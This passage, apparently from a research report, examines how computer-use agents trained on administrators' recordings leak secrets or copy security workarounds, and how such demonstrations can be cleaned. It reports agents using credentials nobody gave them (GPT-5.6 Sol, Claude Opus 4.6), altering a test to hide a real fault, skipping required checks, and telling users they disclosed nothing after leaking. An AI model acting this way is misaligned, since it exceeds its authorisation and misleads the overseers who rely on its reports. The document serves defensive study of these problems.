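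More specific instructions reduced leakage. Goel and Gurevych tested three sets of rules on three of the agents. One told the agent to read only what the task required. Another gave it four questions to consider, including whether the information was necessary and appropriate for the recipient. The third required it, before writing anything, to identify the recipient and what that person should receive. On tasks the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also became better at including the information they were supposed to share.

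Filtering the finished message with a separate model reduced leakage across all scenarios from 37.7% to 10.2%, but it made the messages much less useful by comparison. The share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and removed details that the recipient needed.

These results support telling an agent what each person may receive, for example that payroll clerks can see the export's status but not the server's address. But they don't justify relying on such rules to protect a password, because even one leak in a hundred conversations would be too many if the password opened the payroll database.

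*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a less obvious kind of disclosure, in which an agent reveals secrets through its clicks. The secrets were private facts about the user, such as their occupation or union membership, not passwords or tokens.

In each test, the agent first learned a fact on one website, then did an unrelated task on another. The second site offered options that each matched a different possible fact, along with a general option that revealed nothing. For example, an agent that had read the user's job title might choose between resources for doctors, resources for teachers and a general collection. Every option completed the task. The user had told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

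The experiment covered 100 tasks, six models and 9,760 sessions. In 7,630 sessions, the agent had learned a private fact, and it chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. In the rest, the agent went straight to the second site without learning anything, and it chose the general option 87.2% of the time. This comparison shows that what the agents had learned changed what they clicked, and that they weren't simply ignoring the general option.

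The agents often seemed to understand the instruction but not realize that it applied to clicks. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote a note that it would not share the information, but it still revealed it in 56.7% of those sessions. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it hadn't disclosed anything personal.

The instruction's wording may explain part of this. "Don't tell" most naturally refers to writing or saying something, so a more explicit rule about choices might have worked better. Shahriar and colleagues also used simple websites they had built, and kept the agent's full history in its context. An agent that clears its history between sites might leak less.

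A comparable leak from an administrator's agent could expose an access path. Suppose a clerk asks the agent for help with a stalled export, and the agent opens an unlisted admin page in a browser that the clerk can see. The clerk could read the page's address even if the agent obeyed an instruction never to mention the page. If the agent then told the clerk's manager that it had disclosed nothing, the company would need its own log of the agent's actions to discover the leak.

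An agent might guard a password more carefully than a server name or a job title, because a password is more obviously sensitive.

*AgentTell* also found that agents leaked a fact more often if they had needed it for the first task. They wrote such facts into their notes in 93.3% of sessions, compared with 25.5% when the first task didn't require the fact. Once a fact was in the notes, agents revealed it in more than 80% of sessions, whether or not the first task had required it. The experiment didn't test removing the notes, but these results suggest that keeping a secret out of an agent's memory may be more effective than telling the agent not to share it.

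## Do agents copy workarounds and undocumented access paths?

An agent that learns by watching people work will see many security workarounds, because well-meaning people use them all the time. The best field evidence comes from hospitals, where the pressure to get work done is unusually strong.

### What people do

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and concluded that workarounds were the norm. Entire hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped the password to the device. At one hospital, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors meant to log them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to stop sessions from timing out. An agent trained on a recording of those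 keyboards would learn a key press that serves only to defeat a security control.

The staff had practical reasons. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and he estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in.

Some workarounds are safe only if the person finishes them. One records system required clinicians to order blood thinners for certain patients before ending a session, even if the patients were already taking them. Clinicians ordered the second dose, quit, logged back in and cancelled it. The extra dose could have killed a patient who received it. An agent trained on a recording that stopped when the clinician quit would learn to place the order but not to cancel it.

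Koppel and colleagues also found that workarounds "often are taught as correct practice". A new nurse who learns by watching may not know that she is breaking a rule, and an agent is even less likely to detect that it is breaking one.

The evidence on system administrators is thinner. *Beliefs about Cybersecurity Rules and Passwords* (Koppel, Blythe and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 15 people who administered systems or wrote security policy, along with 13 general users. One of the general users wrote that administrators "routinely ignore" the requirement to manage systems from a separate account. When asked when most staff would feel justified in getting around access rules, 79% of the professionals chose critical tasks, such as saving a life or keeping the power grid running, and 71% chose cases where someone had officially taught staff the workaround.

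ITPro's *Privileged accounts risk security, ISO compliance* describes a survey of 270 firms. Of the firms that claimed to follow ISO 27001, an information security standard, 41% broke its rules, for example by letting privileged users share accounts. The software company CA commissioned the survey and may have had a commercial interest in the result.

Undocumented access paths are also common. In a 2008 survey of 316 members of an Oracle users' group, almost a third said users could bypass applications and reach data directly in the database, according to eWeek's *Enterprise Security Requires Shared and Privileged Account Password Management*. An agent that learned this route would skip any checks the application makes before displaying or changing a record. Many companies have probably closed such routes since then.

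There appears to be no survey of how often administrators use emergency accounts for routine work.

### Why imitation preserves a workaround

Training a model to predict the operator's next action, as OpenCUA does, is called behaviour cloning. It minimises this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log π(action | observation, goal)

Here, π(action | observation, goal) is the probability the model assigns to the action the operator took, and Σ sums the results over every recorded step. With natural logarithms, a recorded action given a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 5% adds about 3.0. Training therefore lowers the loss by raising the probability the model assigns to whatever the operator did.

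The formula has no term for whether the operator was authorised or whether the reason for an exception still applies. If an administrator silences an alert in every recording, a model that leaves the alert on scores worse than one that silences it.

Many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. This training is unlikely to remove a workaround unless the reward also penalises policy violations, since a workaround usually completes the task.

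Skill induction doesn't use this formula, but it has the same limitation. The model that writes the skill can describe what the administrator did, but the reasons can only be inferred.

### An emergency account in 30 of 100 demonstrations

Suppose a company trains an agent on 100 recordings of administrators restarting the payroll export. In 70 of them, the administrator signs in with her normal account. In the other 30, the login service is down, so she uses an emergency account, as policy allows. The recorder captures only the payroll window, which looks the same in both cases until she chooses an account.

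Let p be the probability that the model gives to the emergency account. The loss for this one choice, across all 100 recordings, is:

loss = −30 log(p) − 70 log(1 − p)

| Probability of using the emergency account (p) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 138.9 |
| 5% | 93.5 |
| 30% | 61.1 |
| 50% | 69.3 |

The loss is lowest where 30/p = 70/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.3. A model that almost never used the emergency account would have a much higher loss than one that used it at the administrators' average rate.

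On an ordinary day, the login service works and nobody needs the emergency account, but the model's input is the same payroll window as during an outage. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it will use the emergency account in about 30 of every 100 ordinary restarts. It will also try the normal account in about 70 of every 100 outages, when that account can't work.

Some agents always take the most likely action instead. An agent like this trained on these recordings would never use the emergency account, but if 51 of the 100 recordings came from outages, it would use the account every time. That could easily happen, since people have more reason to record a difficult repair than a routine restart.

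If every recording included the login service's status, the model could learn to use the emergency account only when the service was down, and the loss for this choice could fall almost to zero. Adding more recordings without that status would not help, because even 10,000 in the same proportions would only fix the model's prediction more firmly at 30%.

Real recordings usually contain some clue, such as an error message, but the clue can mislead the model. Suppose the 30 outage recordings show the normal login failing just before the administrator switches accounts. The model could learn to use the emergency account whenever a login fails. A payroll clerk's login would also fail if she had no permission to restart the export, and the agent would then switch to the emergency account, as it had learned to do in an outage.

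### Do shortcuts carry over to new tasks?

No published study appears to have trained an agent on real administrators' workarounds. The closest direct test of imitation is *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model to copy how a stronger model, GPT-5.2, worked in customer-management software. The small model read each page as an accessibility tree and produced clicks and typed text, much as an agent trained on recordings would.

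In one version, GPT-5.2 had instructions to work safely, for example by notifying the user before saving personal information, and in the other it had none. The researchers then measured how much the small model's actions differed from its teacher's.

| Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety instructions | 15.8 | 16.9 |

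The small model copied the careless and careful teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it copied the careless teacher almost as well as before, but the careful teacher much less well. The same pattern appeared in a simulated drone that had to avoid dangerous areas or cope with disturbances.

Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour depends on a task's details in a more complicated way than behaviour that aims only to complete the task. They proved that, for a simple class of control problems and under certain conditions, a small change in the task can change the best safe behaviour much more than it changes the best behaviour that ignores safety.

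This suggests that an agent that learns from recordings of a company's administrators may repeat the main steps of a repair on a new system but omit the precautions, so recording careful administrators is only a partial protection. But the error score measures similarity to the teacher, not harm, and the careless teacher ignored safety but did not break a company's policy.

### How an exception becomes a rule

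Agents that learn through notes can turn a single exception into a general rule. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about the instruction for later use. A separate model judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than what the user had said.

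In new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs without the notes. With the notes loaded, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues explain part of the problem by comparing a memory that records an action and the situation it suits with one that records only the action. In the payroll example, the first might be "During a login outage, use the emergency account", and the second "Use the emergency account". If outages affect five days a year, an agent that follows the second note is wrong to use the account on the other 360.

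Keeping the condition in the record helps, but it isn't enough. When the researchers gave the agents the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs.

Another of their experiments resembles an administrator silencing an alert. Agents first repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes on the procedure. Later, they encountered a correct test that had caught a real fault, a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with the notes changed the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 runs without notes.

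These agents learned from their own work and from users' instructions, not from watching someone. The researchers also loaded the notes automatically, whether or not they were relevant, and a system that retrieved notes selectively might do better. Still, this is probably the best evidence that an agent can misuse an exception that was legitimate when the agent learned it.

An agent can also carry over an exception from its own earlier actions, without a note. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models small enough to run on one graphics processor. In one task, an agent deleted old files but had to keep any under a legal hold. If it had correctly deleted a file whose hold had been lifted, it was more likely to delete a later file whose hold was still active. In the worst-affected model, the share of runs without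 a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%, while in two of the larger models it fell by about one percentage point or less.

Tian and colleagues then replaced the earlier deletion in the agents' histories with a decision to skip the file, which made the agents more likely to skip the protected file too. The agents were repeating their previous action instead of checking the new file. Writing each file's status next to its name removed at least 87% of the effect.

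An agent that reads a human demonstration while it works might follow an exception in the same way, though these agents were following their own decisions. If so, stating the login service's current status next to the emergency account option would help.

Skill files can also make unsafe actions easier even when they don't describe any. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models skills containing only legitimate procedures. On average, the skills raised both success on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions under harmful requests by 10.3 percentage points. Skills distilled from earlier runs led to more unsafe actions than the full records of those runs. The unsafe-action rates don't apply directly to a payroll clerk who needs help with a stalled export, because her request isn't harmful.

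*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with misleading memories and reports that they may treat risky behaviour as normal when their memories describe it as common or accepted. Agents also followed workflows that had succeeded before, even when this meant sharing passwords. An administrator's skill file could have the same effect if it lists "silence the alert" as an ordinary step.

### Can a bad habit spread through training?

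Training on one bad habit could also affect unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

That control matters for recordings of administrators because an administrator who uses an emergency account in an outage has a good reason, whereas the insecure code suggested an assistant that was deceiving its user. The habit seems less likely to spread if the training data includes the reason. Nobody has tested how a model would generalise from recordings that include only the clicks.

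*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training models on ordinary agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful instructions and less likely to refuse. A company that trains an agent on recordings of its operators could therefore make the agent less cautious even if the recordings contain no workarounds.

Recordings of administrators may be worse than recordings of ordinary tasks in this respect. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), three models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on helpful answers to harmless requests they had tended to refuse. The effect appeared only when the training answers differed greatly from the model's initial reactions and the model could not close that gap by learning a superficial pattern.

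Administrators often have legitimate reasons to turn off alerts, delete logs and sign in as other users, but these actions look suspicious out of context, and a cautious model might hesitate over any of them. Training it not to hesitate could change what it refuses more generally. This is an inference, because the experiment used written requests and answers rather than recordings of computer work.

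### Agents that used credentials they had found

Some agents use credentials that nobody gave them, even when no human has shown them how. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a remote job running, but the job could not read its files in cloud storage. The model searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied an access token file and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find or move credentials.

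OpenAI says that Sol took this kind of seriously unwanted action more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason. Instructions that emphasise persistence could make the problem worse, and telling an agent to keep trying until payroll runs may be one of them.

OpenAI reports that while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Sol's ability to attack a simulated network, the model reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly readable. The testers had not told the model exactly how it could use the internet, which may have contributed.

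Anthropic reported similar behaviour in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it found another person's access token on an internal system and used it, although it knew whose token it was. In another case, the model found a Slack token and used it to post a question from its user's account.

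In tests with broken web pages, Opus 4.6 often ran its own code in the page or used interfaces that the developers had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the visible controls. However, it was slightly less likely than its predecessor to use the most blatant shortcuts that the testers had planted, such as credentials for getting past a login page.

None of these agents was copying a person, so the cases can't show that demonstrations cause the behaviour, but they do show that an agent may use a credential just because it works. With a demonstration, the agent wouldn't have to search for the credential, and the emergency account would look like an approved part of the job. Since these agents found workarounds without demonstrations, removing workarounds from recordings won't stop an agent from finding its own, which is one reason for the server to check every request, whatever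 the agent has learned.

### Why a search for secrets misses workarounds

A text search can find many secrets by their format, but whether an action is a workaround depends on the company's rules and the situation at the time.

Suppose an administrator records the payroll restart twice, with the same clicks and the same emergency account. The login service is down the first time, but the second time it is working and she is just in a hurry. If the recordings are identical, no program can tell the two cases apart without outside information, such as the outage log and the policy on emergency accounts.

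A company would benefit from searching for the emergency account's name. The search would flag all 30 recordings from the earlier example, but a person would still have to decide which uses were justified. It would also miss workarounds that nobody had thought to list.

Redacting passwords from recordings doesn't prevent agents from learning workarounds. If software blanks out the password for an emergency account, the recording still shows the administrator choosing that account. An agent could learn to make the same choice and get the password from somewhere else.

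### Can safety training or human review remove the habit?

Safety training may, however, override a copied habit. Modern models often do resist. Without notes, the agents in the confirmation experiment almost always made the necessary check. Bad lessons also affect some models less than others. Liang and colleagues found that on coding tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, notes from legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

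Targeted training can help further. Tian and colleagues trained the affected models on pairs of items, one still restricted and one whose restriction had been lifted, using decisions from a model that handled both well. After this training, almost all runs were free of violations. A company could build similar pairs from its own procedures, showing the emergency account used during an outage and the normal account used on an ordinary day.

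But safety training can't supply facts the model lacks. A model may have learned that emergency accounts are generally sensitive, but not that this company allows them only during a login outage. It also can't identify a jump host as off limits to payroll staff unless that rule appears in its instructions or on the screen.

Human review can fill that gap if the reviewer knows the policy. A colleague from the same team may not be the best choice, because a workaround that everyone on the team uses looks like the normal procedure. Reading the finished instructions may not be enough either. In the confirmation experiment, the breadth of a note's wording did not reliably predict how often agents acted unsafely with it, so it is sensible to also test the agent on a routine task.

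The reviewer should also talk to the administrator. Koppel and colleagues found that they could not understand hospital workarounds from access rules and computer logs alone, and had to interview staff and watch them work. For the payroll export, the most useful question to ask the administrator would be when following the recording would be wrong.

Recording workarounds can also reveal problems that the company should fix. In the hospitals, managers rarely noticed workarounds, so the organisations kept using security measures that didn't work. If 30 of 100 payroll recordings show administrators using an emergency account, the company has learned that its login service fails too often or that administrators find the normal route too slow. It could repair the service or create an approved way to restart the export without emergency access.

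That benefit depends on how the company treats the people it records. If it punishes the first administrator it records using a workaround, her colleagues will probably turn off the recorder before they use one.

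## How can demonstrations be cleaned before an agent learns from them?

A company can keep a secret out of a demonstration by recording on a system that holds no real secrets, or by stopping the recorder before the secret appears. Otherwise it must redact the finished recording by finding the secret and removing or masking it. Redaction is the least dependable method because it misses any secret that a person or program fails to detect.

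### Staged systems and dummy accounts

A staged environment is a copy of a system that a company sets up for recording, with invented data and dummy accounts that work nowhere else. The payroll administrator could restart the export there just as she would on the live system, and a password stolen from the recording would give access to nothing of value. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, similarly replaced private content in documents with material from fictional profiles but kept the clues that each task depends on.

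The quickest way to build a staged system is to clone the live one, but the clone will include the live configuration files and any API keys in them. The builder should replace every credential in the clone, rename the servers and block connections to the live network. If the servers keep their real names, the recordings will still reveal how the company's network is laid out.

When work can only be done on the live system, the company can give the administrator a temporary account and close it when the recording ends. It can also limit the recorder to a list of permitted applications. This is safer than a list of excluded ones because a newly installed application, such as a chat program, isn't recorded until someone adds it to the list. But an administrator's list would have to include the terminal, which can display almost anything.

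### What staged recordings leave out

Recordings made in a staged system can miss the exceptions that are much of the reason to record an administrator. A staged payroll system has no outages unless someone causes them, so a hundred recordings made there might show only normal logins and never an outage in which policy allows the emergency account. An agent trained on them wouldn't learn to misuse that account, but it also wouldn't know what to do in an outage.

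Some evidence suggests that artificial data loses useful detail. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly from students, to study when an AI assistant should offer help. People turned to AI tools in bursts separated by long gaps. When a language model decided at the same moments whether to ask for help, its requests were much more evenly spread, with a burstiness score of 0.166, compared with 0.787 for people. Models trained on the real data also performed substantially better than those trained on synthetic data. But the synthetic data came from a language model, and people working in a staged environment would probably behave more naturally than the model did.

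A company can recover some of the exceptions by staging failures. Working from last year's incident reports, it could switch off the staged login service and ask the administrator to restart payroll. The recorder should also capture the login service's status. This method only covers failures that somebody wrote down. When a new failure occurs, the company could record the real repair, have the administrator re-enact it on the staged system, and delete the original recording.

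### Leaving secrets out while recording

Manual pausing, such as Meta's 30-minute pause button, depends on the operator remembering to use it. A better recorder would pause automatically when a password manager comes to the foreground or a terminal turns off echo. It could also have a button that discards the last minute, because people often notice a secret only after it has appeared. Both controls have to act on every channel at once, including the microphone.

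Skipping protected password fields is also worthwhile, although it does nothing for a password in a terminal command.

If the recorder pauses while the operator signs in, the recording jumps from a login page to an open database. A model that writes a skill from this recording may invent the missing step. The recorder can avoid this by inserting a short note in the gap, such as "operator signs in".

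*MobileRL* (2025), a project that trains agents to use phones, filters screenshots and page structure before storing them and keeps no raw data. This leaves no archive of originals to steal, but if the filter removes a harmless button label by mistake, nobody can restore it. The filter checks text for personal data such as phone numbers and bank details, and images for faces, QR codes and readable text. Checking for QR codes also matters when recording administrators, because the QR code that a website displays to set up an authenticator app usually contains the secret from which the app generates every later login code.

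### Secret scanners

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. For example, long-lived access key IDs from Amazon's cloud service begin with `AKIA`. *SecretSifter* (2026) scans live web traffic and can import saved browser traffic, so a company could use a similar tool on the page source in its recordings. On a mock insurance website containing invented credentials, SecretSifter reported 29 high-severity findings, including keys for GitHub, Amazon and Stripe and a database password. This test shows the range of formats it can detect, but because the website was built to contain such credentials, it doesn't measure how many a scanner would miss in real recordings.

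A company should scan the pages it captured for API keys, even if it has already scanned its own source code. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) studied exposed API keys from 14 service providers and found that most had leaked when developers' tools assembled a website's code for release. Those keys were visible only on the live site, where a tool that records page source could capture them.

Scanners also look for randomness, because programs generate most API keys at random. A common measure is entropy, in bits per character:

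H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here, p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits, while `aaaaaaaa` scores 0. The scanner flags any string that scores above a chosen threshold.

Entropy is a poor way to detect passwords that people make up. `Summer2026!` scores about 3.10 bits, the same as the server name `pay-jump-02`, because both have 11 characters, two of which appear twice. The ordinary word "configuration" scores higher, at 3.24. A threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag much of the English text in the recording.

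For these passwords, context is a better clue. A scanner can flag whatever follows `--password=`, however ordinary it looks. The company can also search the demonstrations for the exact passwords stored in its vault. The search program would have access to every secret in the vault, so it should run somewhere just as well protected.

### Reading text from video

To scan a video, software first has to turn each frame into text with optical character recognition (OCR). *psc2code* (2021), a project that extracts code from programming videos, explains that OCR often makes mistakes on video because it generally needs images at 300 dots per inch, and frames usually have far fewer. The mouse cursor can also cause errors. In one frame it covered part of an "s", which Google's OCR service read as "f". An error like that would make a search for an exact password fail, even though a person watching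 the video could still read the password. The search should therefore accept near matches.

*PerceptFence* (2026) tests redaction using fake secrets. It displays them on eight types of screen, including a terminal, a configuration file and a private SSH key, runs OCR on the images, and checks whether each secret is still recoverable after redaction. A company could run the same test with its own terminal colours and fonts.

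### AI models as detectors

An AI model can use context that fixed patterns miss, such as a label next to a number. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models find private information in 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs on Android and desktop PCs. Human annotators had marked the private information in each screenshot. On average, the models did much worse on PCs than on Android.

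| Task | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a screenshot contains private information | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Find each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Find it and label its risk, category and relevance to the task correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A model got credit for finding an item only if it transcribed nearly all the text and drew a box that closely matched the annotators' box. This strict standard makes sense because a misplaced redaction box leaves the item visible. The PC screens contained more text and more private items at once, and an administrator's console probably would too.

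These rates may not apply to passwords and API keys, because most of the labels covered personal data, such as names and browsing history. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models would probably do better.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on that hides private information from web agents while they work. It avoids the problem of drawing boxes by starting from the page source. It gives each piece of text an ID and uses a model on the user's own computer to identify the private ones. It can then delete those pieces and redraw the page before taking a screenshot, so one detection cleans both the source and the image.

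PrivWeb's local model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 75.4% accuracy on 2,189 private items from 107 browsing sessions. A smaller local model reached 58.9%. GPT-4o averaged 82.1%, but using it requires sending unredacted pages to another company.

PrivWeb can't detect text in embedded PDFs or in a canvas, an area of a web page that a program draws as an image. Many browser-based terminals and remote desktops use a canvas, so this gap would affect administrators more than most people. In a 14-person study, participants felt that PrivWeb protected their personal information better than a version without privacy controls. The study measured perceptions, not how often the agent completed its tasks.

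### Why a 99% detection rate is not enough

A secret usually stays on screen for many frames, and redaction has to cover it in all of them. Tang and colleagues' recorder took one screenshot per second, so at that rate an API key visible for 40 seconds would appear in 40 frames. If a detector catches 99% of appearances, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching all 40 is:

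0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one secret in three would remain visible in at least one frame.

| Appearances caught | Secrets removed from all 40 frames |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% |

Ten such secrets would all disappear from a recording only about 2% of the time at a 99% detection rate.

Real errors are correlated across frames. If OCR software can't read grey text on a black background in one frame, it probably can't in the next. Suppose a detector catches 99 out of every 100 secrets in every frame and always misses the other one. It catches 99% of appearances and fully removes 99% of secrets, instead of the 67% it would remove if errors were independent. The missed secret stays visible for the full 40 seconds, and running the same detector again won't find it. Developers should measure how many secrets their software removes completely, since the share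 of appearances caught can be misleading.

Tracking a value across frames helps when the detector misses it in only some of them. Once the software finds a password in one frame, it can search for the same password in the others and mask that part of the screen until the text moves or changes. If errors were independent, a secret would go undetected only if the detector missed it 40 times in a row, which is extremely unlikely. Tracking can't help if the detector never finds the secret, but the accessibility tree or key log may supply the exact characters that the OCR software misread.

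Tracking also has to cover partial values. While an administrator types a password into a command, successive frames show its first letter, then the first two, and so on, so the software should mask the text from the moment she starts typing.

### Cleaning every channel together

If a developer blurs a password in the video but leaves it in the key log, anyone with the files can still read it. Training on such a recording may also be riskier than training on the original because, as in the OpenAI experiment with reference codes, the model would have to memorise a password it could otherwise have copied from the screen.

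A safer process takes each secret found in one channel and searches for it in all the others, including window titles, file names, speech transcripts and any commentary that a model has written about the recording. If the recordings share a timeline, the software can also use the time when a password appears in the key log to find the part of the video to check.

The same password can look different in each place. The raw key log stores it as separate key presses, perhaps including a typo and a backspace, so the software must reconstruct the text before searching it. In a web address, `Summer2026!` may become `Summer2026%21`. In base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, it becomes `U3VtbWVyMjAyNiE=`. PerceptFence includes base64 secrets in its test screens for Kubernetes, a server management tool.

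The list of secrets for this search is easier for a thief to use than the recordings, so the company should encrypt it and delete it after the cleaning.

### Placeholders

Deleting a password removes the secret but also hides what the administrator did. A placeholder is a label that replaces the value and describes what belongs there. In an invented example, the recorded action might change like this:

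```text
Before: write("Summer2026!")
After:  insert_secret("PAYROLL_DB_PASSWORD")
```

The agent can then learn "insert the database password here" without learning the password, and a credential broker can supply the real value when the agent does the job.

Each redacted value needs its own placeholder, used consistently. If a recording involves two databases and the software labels both passwords `[PASSWORD]`, the agent can't learn which password belongs to which database. *CAPED* (2026), a privacy filter for phone agents, uses the same label, such as `[PERSON_1]`, in the written task and on the redacted screen so that the agent can match them. A company could keep labels consistent across recordings by labeling each secret with the name of its entry in the company's password vault.

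The same approach can protect an agent's notes. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes another system, MemPrivacy, that finds private text on the user's device and replaces it with typed placeholders in the agent's memory.

Labelled placeholders are a better replacement for secrets than realistic fake values. An agent may learn to type a fake password because nothing marks it as fake. Fake values work better for customer names and addresses, where the agent needs a normal-looking record.

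### What masking costs the agent

GUIGuard-Bench also measured how masking affects agents' plans. Seven models planned the same tasks from the original and the protected screenshots, and GPT-5 scored how closely the two plans matched, from 0 to 4. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL tried to recover private items from the protected screenshots.

| Protection | Average plan score | Items Claude did not recover | Items Qwen did not recover |
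|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 1.97 | 93.4% | 98.1% |
| Mosaic | 2.06 | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Random blocks | 2.11 | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Realistic replacement text | 1.79 | 81.2% | 87.4% |

Replacement text did worst on planning and let Claude recover the most hidden information. Black boxes and mosaics gave similar protection, but a solid box is the better choice for a password because a mosaic preserves some information about the pixels beneath it. An attacker may be able to test possible passwords against the pattern.

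Planning scores depended more on the model than on the mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.83, close to the 3.0 that *GUIGuard-Bench* treats as acceptable, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating computers, averaged 0.55.

Masking also made models worse at clicking. On 970 Android screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked the correct target 96.5% of the time without masking and 70.6% with black boxes over the private information. On live phone tasks, masking only high-risk information lowered an agent's success rate moderately, while masking medium- and low-risk information as well lowered it substantially. Letting the agent see the private information it needed for the task helped, but it still did much worse than without masking.

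These results support masking secrets narrowly. An agent rarely needs to read a password to decide where to click, so a small box over the password should barely affect its performance. Hiding every server name could affect it more, because the agent may need the name to choose the right server. However, GUIGuard-Bench didn't train agents on masked screens, and such training might help them handle the missing information.

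### Human review in AgentNet and other datasets

AgentNet, OpenCUA's dataset, relied mainly on people to keep private information out. Annotators signed a consent form that explained what the recorder would collect and prohibited them from recording sensitive information. After the annotators reviewed and uploaded their recordings, a member of the team checked each task, and GPT-4o later rated its privacy sensitivity as none, low, medium or high.

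Wang and colleagues rejected tasks containing private information instead of redacting them. This avoids keeping recordings that are only partly redacted, and it suits a dataset of common applications because another annotator can demonstrate a similar task. A company with only one recording of a rare outage would lose much more by rejecting it.

GPT-4o sometimes gave a high rating just because a password field was visible, even though the user had typed nothing into it. People made fewer such mistakes, but they were slower and their judgments could vary. GPT-4o also worked from written records of each task, so it could miss an API key that appeared only in the video. The check sent those records to OpenAI, so a company that copied this method would also send it any secrets its own reviewers had missed.

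Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset excludes people who decided not to take part once they understood the risks from the consent form. If the most cautious administrators refuse to be recorded, an agent could end up learning from the less cautious ones.

In ProAgentBench, a model first rated every screenshot. The people who had been recorded then reviewed the screenshots it marked as suitable to keep, and could keep, blur or delete each one. Finally, software searched for fixed patterns such as phone numbers. It also rechecked neighbouring screenshots if several from the same event had been deleted. Tang and colleagues permanently deleted high-risk screenshots, replaced them with written descriptions, and deleted the original OCR text.

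Reviewing everything by hand takes a long time. At one screenshot per second, 500 hours of work could produce 1.8 million images. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need another 500 hours, although removing duplicates would reduce the time.

Human annotators also miss private information. GUIGuard-Bench's annotators followed written guidelines, and a senior annotator reviewed their work. Claude still recovered 6.6% of the private items after every region the annotators had marked was covered with a black box. The benchmark's developers traced most of these leaks to text or small interface elements the annotators had overlooked.

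A dataset can be clean enough for internal training but not for publication. *AndroidLab* (2024), a project for training and testing phone agents, masked and replaced usernames and chat logs before training but still kept that data out of its public release.

### Reviewing workarounds and access paths

Someone reviewing a workaround needs to know the company's policy and have the records from the day it was recorded. For the payroll recording, they would check the change requests to see whether the administrator was allowed to silence the alert.

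If the operator wasn't allowed to turn off the alert, it would be better to record the task again using the approved procedure than to cut those few seconds from the video. After a cut, the next frames would still show the alert turned off, and the agent might learn that this is normal. If policy allowed the exception, the reviewer should keep it and add the condition in writing, such as "only during a login outage".

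Software can do more of the cleaning for access paths. It can extract every server name and web address from the recording and compare them with the company's inventory of systems. It can then keep the names that any employee may know and replace restricted ones with placeholders. An address that isn't in the inventory should go to the network team, because it may belong to a forgotten server that they need to secure or shut down.

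A company shouldn't rely on a general privacy detector to clean demonstrations. In GUIGuard-Bench, Qwen3.5 found only 7.2% of items in the category that includes IP addresses and device identifiers. Even when an address is found, replacing it may not be enough, because a page title or a row of distinctive buttons can still reveal which admin page the recording shows.

### Deleting the originals

Redaction protects little if the original recordings remain on a shared drive. *ReVision* (2026), which describes a way to make computer-use agents cheaper to run, recommends storing raw recordings only when necessary and setting a retention policy. A company could delete each original once its cleaned version passes review, or after 14 days at the latest. Without that deadline, originals would stay in storage for as long as their reviews were delayed.

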